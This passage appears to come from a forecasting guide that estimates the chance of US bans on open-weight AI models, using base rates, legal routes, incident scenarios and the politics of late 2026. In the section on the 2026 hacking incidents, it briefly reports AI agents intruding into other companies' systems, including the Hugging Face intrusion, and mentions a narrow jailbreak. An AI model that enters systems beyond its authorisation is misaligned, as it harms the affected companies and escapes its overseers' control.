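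Sudden actions by the executive branch are the most alarming comparison. In February 2026 the Pentagon declared Anthropic a supply-chain risk, and in June Commerce sent its letter about Fable 5 and Mythos 5. Bloomberg's *Anthropic Shuts Down Mythos Access After Sweeping US Order* (2026) called the June order unprecedented, so a forecaster counting past cases the day before would have found none. According to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), the letter gave no details of the security concern.

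The next table turns these records into probabilities with the constant-rate formula.

| Comparison | Record up to 4 December 2026 | Chance in a year | Chance in 27 days |
|---|---|---|---|
| Supply-chain prohibitions on any product | 2 since May 2019 | 23% | 1.9% |
| Laws banning a named foreign app | 1 since August 2020 | 15% | 1.2% |
| Laws directly limiting AI models | 0 since January 2025 | Too little data | Too little data |
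| Sudden orders against an AI company | 2 since January 2026 | 88% | 15% |

The choice of comparison changes the December figure more than tenfold. The 15% figure is a poor starting point for open weights because neither order applied to an open-weight model and only the June letter cut off public access. If one such order in ten applied to an open model (an illustrative share), the chance in 27 days would be 1.6%. The figures in the first two rows need adjusting down because they cover every kind of product or app, not just AI models, and up because they draw on years when few people in Washington worried about Chinese AI. A reasonable starting point for a public ban on one Chinese model is 1% to 2% for the rest of December and about 10% to 15% for 2027.

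A general limit on American releases of open-weight models has no recent precedent. The closest is the licensing of encryption software in the 1990s, which the government eventually relaxed under pressure from courts and industry. The starting estimate should therefore be much lower, perhaps 2% for 2027 and well below 1% for the rest of December.

### Adding up the routes

A forecaster can check a base rate by estimating the chance of a restriction through each legal route separately, instead of assuming that Commerce can always do something. The illustrative figures below are for a public ban on at least one open-weight model between 4 and 31 December.

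| Route | Chance | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Supply-chain prohibition | 0.2% | No provisional decision is public, and the target normally gets 30 days to reply |
| Sanctions | 0.4% | They can take effect the same day, but officials want to avoid a quarrel with Beijing |
| Letter or order from Commerce | 0.5% | June's letter came without warning, but export rules mostly exclude published weights |
| Executive order | 0.3% | A president can sign one quickly, but the White House says it supports open weights |
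| Act of Congress | 0.1% | The defence bill is nearly finished, and its known AI provisions concern chips |

The total is 1.5%. Adding the probabilities works here because they are so small. If they were larger, the forecaster would have to subtract the chance that two routes both produce a ban.

This total of 1.5% is about half the 2.9% from the July price, which seems right, since there was almost no time left for the slowest routes. The difference is too small to be worth disputing, but someone who estimates 10% should be able to name the route that accounts for the extra probability.

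### With and without a serious incident

Over a longer period, much depends on whether something frightening happens first. Let T stand for a triggering incident and R for the restriction. Then:

*P(R) = P(T) × P(R|T) + (1 − P(T)) × P(R|not T)*

P(R|T) means the chance of the restriction if the incident happens. For 2027, let R be a federal action that stops American hosts from offering at least one open-weight model. Let T be an attack in the United States that officials publicly blame on an open-weight model and that kills someone or does more than $1 billion in damage. As illustrative inputs, take a 25% chance of the incident, a 30% chance of the restriction if it happens and a 5% chance if it doesn't:

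*0.25 × 0.30 + 0.75 × 0.05 = 0.1125, or about 11%*

Changing one input at a time shows how much each matters.

| Input changed | Low value and result | High value and result |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of an incident, 25% | 10% gives 7.5% | 50% gives 17.5% |
| Chance of a restriction after an incident, 30% | 10% gives 6% | 60% gives 19% |
| Chance of a restriction without one, 5% | 2% gives 9% | 10% gives 15% |

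The estimate is most sensitive to the chance of a restriction without an incident, because there is a 75% chance that no incident occurs. Raising this input by one percentage point raises the estimate by 0.75 points, compared with 0.25 points for either of the other two inputs. Forecasters can narrow down the chance of a restriction without an incident fairly well by looking at laws and politics. They know much less about how officials would react to an attack, so the chance of a restriction after an incident produces the widest range of estimates. The possibility of an incident hardly affects the estimate for December alone, because the incident and the official response would both have to happen within 27 days.

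### Alexander's prediction and the hacking incidents of 2026

Scott Alexander's August 2026 essay in Astral Codex Ten implies a very high P(R|T) and a very low P(R|not T). He thinks the public hates preparing for threats but loves reacting to them, and cites 9/11, Covid and the Hugging Face incident. He expects criminals to use open models for hacks that do billions of dollars in damage, after which "everyone will panic and ban open-weights AI". He also thinks a campaign for a ban before then would fail and use up its supporters' political capital.

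He gives no probabilities. If we take his argument to mean a 60% chance of a serious incident in 2027, a 90% chance of a ban after one and a 2% chance without one, the total chance of a ban is 55%, five times the first estimate. Most of that difference depends on whether he is right about the reaction to an incident.

The hacking incidents of 2026 are a partial test of whether such incidents lead to restrictions on open models. After OpenAI linked its own agents to the Hugging Face intrusion in July, Anthropic also admitted that its models had entered other companies' systems. Within weeks the White House exempted open models from its voluntary tests, as *White House AI vetting plan to exempt lower-cost 'open' models* (Dahlkamp, Bordelon and Haslett, 2026) reported. Xinhua's *白宫AI审查排除美国开放权重模型* (2026), citing American press reports, said that only closed American models with the most advanced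 hacking abilities would go through the tests.

A later voluntary accord addressed such incidents more directly. The companies that signed it promised internal controls to ensure that models "do not access digital or technical systems in unexpected ways", according to CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026). The accord is a reaction, as Alexander would expect, but it is much weaker than a ban.

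Alexander could fairly answer that these intrusions involved closed models during their developers' own work, and that no criminals took part. The breach of South Korean banks, in which the attacker reportedly used a DeepSeek model, fits his scenario better, but the House chairmen who cited it did not call for a general ban. The victims were foreign, so American politicians were under less pressure. None of the 2026 incidents met all his conditions, so they count only moderately against his theory. A forecaster testing it further should decide beforehand how large an incident must be to count. Otherwise anyone can dismiss an incident that doesn't lead to a ban as too small.

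The June order to Anthropic shows that officials sometimes act before a disaster, at least against a company that can switch its model off. Commerce restricted Fable 5 without any known attack, and Anthropic wrote that officials had given it only verbal evidence of a narrow jailbreak.

Both findings are reasons to move the estimate away from Alexander's view, towards something like the 30% and 5% used above. There are also reasons not to put the first number much lower. Xinhua also reported that open models could face review later if their capabilities jumped. In November, House members from both parties founded an AI Safety and Innovation Caucus, which Lau and colleagues describe as a rapid-response body for AI malfunctions, so Congress would have a group ready to write a bill. The model's origin would matter too. After an attack with Kimi, officials could ban a Chinese product and leave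 American releases alone, so an attack with an American open model would be more likely to lead to a general limit.

### The politics of December 2026

The White House says it supports open weights, which makes a general limit on American releases less likely but protects Chinese models less. This support is also only a stated position. Dawn's *US crackdown on top AI fuels open-source surge* noted that June's restrictions on closed models "blindsided the tech world" because they came from a White House opposed to regulation.

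US officials are considering a disclosure rule for Chinese models, which would be milder than a ban. The Treasury and the White House science office have discussed making companies such as Airbnb disclose their use of Chinese AI on their websites, according to a Reuters report in The Straits Times, *Trump administration weighs forcing US firms to disclose Chinese AI use*. Three people described the plan as a way to discourage Chinese models without restrictions that could anger industry or Beijing. These discussions make a disclosure rule more likely and a ban slightly less likely, since officials who are satisfied with disclosure may not pursue a ban. Some companies are already reconsidering their use of Chinese models. Cursor told the House committees that it would explore phasing them out because of "geopolitical risk", according to Mint's *Chinese AI models powered SpaceX-owned Cursor*.

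#### Huang's resignation and return

A scandal interrupted the campaigning of Jensen Huang, Nvidia's chief executive and the most prominent American advocate of open weights. On 29 October The New York Times reported that US intelligence officials believed Alice Huang, a former executive at Nvidia's customer Megaspeed, was a Chinese intelligence asset and had a close relationship with him. Lau and colleagues recount that he acknowledged an affair, resigned on 12 November and returned 11 days later, after Trump and Vice-President JD Vance pressed Nvidia's board. Jensen Huang says he did not believe she was a spy and that Nvidia complied with export law, according to IBTimes UK's *'We Cannot Make the Same Mistake'*.

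The affair has clearly made chip controls more likely. Members of both parties attacked Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang in the first week of December. The Republican chairman of the House Foreign Affairs Committee accused him of "willful blindness", according to KIOS's *Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang testifies to Senate committee* (2026). At the Senate hearing on export controls on 3 December, senators asked about smuggling and Megaspeed (Hendrix, 2026, *Transcript of Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang's Testimony Before the Senate Banking Committee*). The anger at Nvidia had not visibly spread to open models.

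The effects on open weights partly cancel out. Luther Lowe of the start-up fund Y Combinator warned in The Straits Times that trouble for Huang "could be a harbinger for a crackdown on open weights". But people familiar with the matter told Reuters that Trump and Vance backed Huang partly because they saw him as the protector of American open-weight models. Their intervention lowers the chance of a general limit under this president, and it is better evidence than an official statement because it took some political effort. Nvidia's weakness may matter more for a restriction on Kimi. Nvidia owns Hugging Face, and a company under investigation might find it hard to refuse a quiet request to remove a Chinese model. Americans would then lose their main source of the model without any formal ban.

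#### The new Congress

Democrats won at least 259 seats in the House and 56 in the Senate, and take control of both chambers on 3 January 2027. Lau and colleagues cite an NBC exit poll in which more than half of voters said AI and data centres strongly influenced their vote. The Democratic win makes compulsory incident reporting and testing more likely in 2027. Democratic Representative Lori Trahan is rewriting the FRONTIER Act to expand incident reporting and add audits, and may go ahead without her Republican co-author. Leadership Now Project, a group of business leaders, wants the government to have the power to halt deployment of models that pose a catastrophic risk. Whether that power covered publishing weights would be crucial for open developers.

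A general limit would still be hard to enact. Democrats need at least four Republican senators to reach the 60 votes that end a filibuster, and they are far short of the two-thirds in each chamber needed to override a veto. Trump does sometimes sign bipartisan laws, including one on 3 December on permits for energy projects and data centres. Neenan (2026), in *Trump Signs Bill to Speed Up Permitting for Energy and Broadband Projects*, called this a rare case of his working with Democrats. That law helps the industry build, so it is weak evidence that he would sign a limit on what the industry may publish.

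Garbarino and Moolenaar, the Republicans who want to keep Chinese models out of federal systems, will lose their chairmanships when the majority changes. A procurement ban could still pass, because earlier bills of this kind had sponsors in both parties.

#### Chips and Beijing

The Commerce Department's November rule and the pending chip bills make further limits on computing power much more likely than limits on weights. Besides restricting remote access, the rule widens licence requirements for chips sent to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, according to Dechert's *New AI Export Controls* (2026). Eastland reports that the Treasury and the National Security Council directed Commerce to issue it, which suggests that senior officials prefer to slow Chinese developers by limiting their computing power. They have less need to ban the finished models if that works, but supporters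 of a ban can argue that it has failed if Kimi keeps improving anyway.

Ongoing talks with Beijing make sanctions and Entity List action less likely. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said in July that Chinese AI companies could face sanctions for distillation, but by late November officials had not punished any of them. This restraint could end quickly if relations broke down, so a forecast for Chinese models should change as relations change, even when nothing has changed in AI. Beijing might also restrict open models before Washington does. Ethan Mollick, a professor at the University of Pennsylvania, told Dawn that China would not want models as dangerous as Mythos to be open either.

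### Updating on news

To update an estimate after news, a forecaster judges how many times likelier the news would be if a restriction were coming than if it were not, and multiplies the odds by that number. For example, an 11% chance is odds of about 1 to 8. If the news is four times as likely when a restriction is coming, the odds become 4 to 8, or 33%.

Events that everyone expects should not change an estimate when they happen. A good forecast already accounts for the Democrats' arrival on 3 January, but a bipartisan announcement that day of a bill on open weights would be new information. The changes in the table are illustrative and start from 11% for a public ban on a Chinese model in 2027 and 2% for a general limit on American releases.

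| Date | Sign | How far to move |
|---|---|---|
| December 2026 | The final defence bill bars contractors from using Chinese models | A federal procurement ban rises above 90%; a public ban rises from 11% to about 13% |
| December 2026 | The final bill leaves this out | A procurement ban by statute before 3 January falls below 2%; the other forecasts stay put |
| 31 December 2026 | Companies in the accord fail to hire the promised outside auditors | Double the odds of a compulsory testing law; raise the general limit from 2% to about 3% |
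| 31 January 2027 | The companies miss the date for minimum internal standards | The same again, if the first failure did not already make it likely |
| About 17 February 2027 | Commerce refuses most licences for existing data centres that serve Chinese companies | Lower a public ban from 11% to about 10%, because new Chinese models will probably come more slowly |
| Any day | Commerce sends Moonshot a provisional prohibition | Raise a public ban from 11% to about 70% |
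| Any day | Government testers find that an open model matches Mythos Preview at hacking | Raise a public ban to about 20% and a general limit to about 4% |
| Any day | Officials blame a deadly or billion-dollar attack on an open model | Raise a public ban to about 30%, and more if the model is Chinese |

The February date assumes that the 90 days Dechert mentions run from 19 November, when the rule took effect.

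Forecasters can overreact at first to a sudden order. Astral Codex Ten reported that when the Pentagon declared Anthropic a supply-chain risk, the Polymarket price on the company reaching a $500 billion valuation in 2026 fell from 90% to 76%, then recovered to 83%. An order may also be short-lived, as when Commerce reversed its June order within three weeks. A forecaster should therefore estimate separately whether a new order will last, unless the question counts an order that lasts a single day. Nor does a lack of news mean that no order exists, since the DHS order against DeepSeek existed for almost three months before the public heard of it.
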